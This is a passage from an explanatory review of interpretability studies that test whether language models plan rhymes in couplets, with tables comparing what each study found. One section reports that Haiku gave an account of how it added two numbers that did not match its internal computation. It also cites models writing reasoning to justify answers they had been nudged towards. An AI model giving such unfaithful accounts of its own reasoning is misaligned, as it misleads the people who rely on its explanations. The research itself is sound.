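Rhyming couplets need more foresight. The 14-billion-parameter model found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound. Hanna and Ameisen traced how the larger models did this and found that these models usually start the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending cause the model to attend to the end of the first line, copy the sound there, and pick a word that matches. When the researchers switched on these features too soon, the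 models rhymed early and sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

To test for planning, the researchers intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme sound and boosting those for another. The larger models then used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly high for models that often miss a rhyme even without interference, and the result meets the first condition.

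For the second condition, they compared lines written with and without steering towards a new rhyme. They removed the last word of each line and had the model complete it while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been written to lead to that rhyme, the model should have been more likely to use the rhyme after that line, but it was equally likely to use it after either one. When they stopped steering, the model often returned to the original rhyme even after the steered line. Steering had changed the models' target rhyme without making the rest of the line fit it.

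A few features did prepare short phrases. In some couplets, for example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in ordinary prose, the larger models sometimes produced a whole suitable phrase, but the result depended heavily on how strong the boost was.

### Why the verdicts differ

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examines the same carrot couplet for features that encode a later word and influence the words before it. It counts a feature as influential only if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the later word, and removes that word from the output. A feature that matters only immediately before the word appears is a sign of improvisation.

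Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but none of its features passed. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step, where information about sound combined with the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". Haiku and Gemma-2-2B both produced a good rhyme, so their behaviour alone would not have revealed the difference.

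The same model sometimes passed the test when it wrote computer code. In one task it had to sort pairs by their second item, which the programming language calls item 1. A feature already promoted "1" when the model was about to write the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket without writing the comma or the rule.

Another example is less convincing. A formula in the model's program contained a "2", and the earliest feature that counted as planning for it was in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the prompt. That seems too early to hold a plan for a formula. Suppressing the feature made the model write a different, incorrect program, but many disturbances could do that. The test requires the intermediate words to change, but it doesn't check whether the original intermediate words made the later word more likely.

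Ma and Rui investigated where language models store the information that controls a rhyme. In 14 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, they swapped activity between couplets at different tokens. They called a token a causally active planning site if the swap changed the rhyme to match the other couplet's. The table shows how often the rhyme changed in four of these models when they swapped activity at every layer.

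| Model | Activity replaced at the first line's last word | Activity replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

No other model exceeded 7% at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. Each figure comes from only five pairs of couplets with 20 attempts each, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too large for the small sample to matter much.

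Replacing the activity at "fright", the last word of the first line, with activity from "fear" is close to giving the model a different first line. The rhyme would change even in a model that looked back at that line only when it reached the rhyming word. A line break, however, has no sound, so the model must have moved any information about the rhyme there or computed it. That information may still be only a copy of the sound to match, and Ma and Rui did not test whether it affected the words between the line break and the rhyme.

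In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude almost the opposite, that planning is universal among the 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included Qwen3, Llama and Gemma. They steered each model by adding to its activity the average difference between first lines with two different rhymes. In all but the models weakest at rhyming, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

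Much of the disagreement is about the token at which steering must work to count as evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues accept steering at the last word of the first line, which worked in every model. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. These measurements largely agree with Ma and Rui's, but Ma and Rui would not count the other models' use of the last word as a planning site at the line break.

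The dispute over the second condition is more substantial. Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word and the first line of the couplet, and had the model finish the line without knowing that it belonged to a couplet. Every model chose words with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as unsteered lines favoured the original one. This suggests that the models wrote towards the rhyme, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found that steered lines gave the new rhyme no advantage.

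The two tests probably differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line, which could hide a small contribution from the context. With the first line removed and the steering switched off, only the context can guide the model to the rhyme. The model may also prepare for the rhyme only in the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads that usually mattered towards the end of the line. If a model writes "bathed in golden" before "light", it will often produce "light" again without the first line, even if it had not planned an ending when it began the line.

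| Study | What it requires | Verdict on couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | representation causes the later word and a context that leads up to it | larger Qwen-3 models meet the first condition but mostly not the second |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | suppressing a feature for the later word changes the words before it and removes it | Gemma-2-2B improvises |
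| Ma and Rui | replacing activity at a token redirects the rhyme | active site at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | early activity controls the rhyme, and the words before it make it more likely | all 23 models plan |

The studies also seem to disagree about "a" and "an", but their tests differed in strictness. When Maar and colleagues steered models at the end of a question from an answer such as "eye" towards one such as "heart", all 23 models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. Only the larger Qwen-3 models met the stricter requirement of reliably choosing the right article. Both results fit a mechanism that exists in small models but is often too weak to overcome their tendency to write "a".

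None of these definitions requires a model to compare possible endings by predicting how good each line would be. In Haiku, "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time, and suppressing one let the other take over. This could be a choice between candidates, or the stronger feature could simply determine the output. The stricter definition of planning that Bush and colleagues applied to Sokoban also requires evaluation, which the rhyme experiments do not test for.

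### Plans written in the output

Many models also write out a readable plan before they answer, but that plan may not be what produces the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its internal features had instead estimated the sum as about 92 and separately worked out that it ended in 5. Haiku gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation could not have produced the answer. Reasoning written before an answer can also mislead. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models wrote reasoning to justify it.

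A written plan counts as a cause only if editing it changes what follows. Suppose a model writes that it will end a line on "night" and then does so. A researcher could change "night" to "day" in the plan and have the model continue from there. If the line now ends on "day", the written plan controls the ending. If it still ends on "night", either the model had settled on the word internally or something else in the prompt determined it. For a longer plan, the researcher would need to edit each part separately, because a model might follow one step and ignore another.

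### Which models the evidence covers

Researchers have published interventions on open models with roughly 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and probing extends to 72 billion. Size alone does not determine whether a model uses the line break, since Gemma-3-27B did and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did not. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Some evidence comes from a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published in May 2026, describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Applied to Opus 4.6, it showed the model planning to end a couplet on "rabbit" before writing the line. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, cautions that these translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined. A translated plan therefore needs testing by intervention, as a probe's prediction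 does. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news summary, Anthropic's researchers ran such a test. They edited the translations and used them to steer the model, and its choice of rhyme changed.
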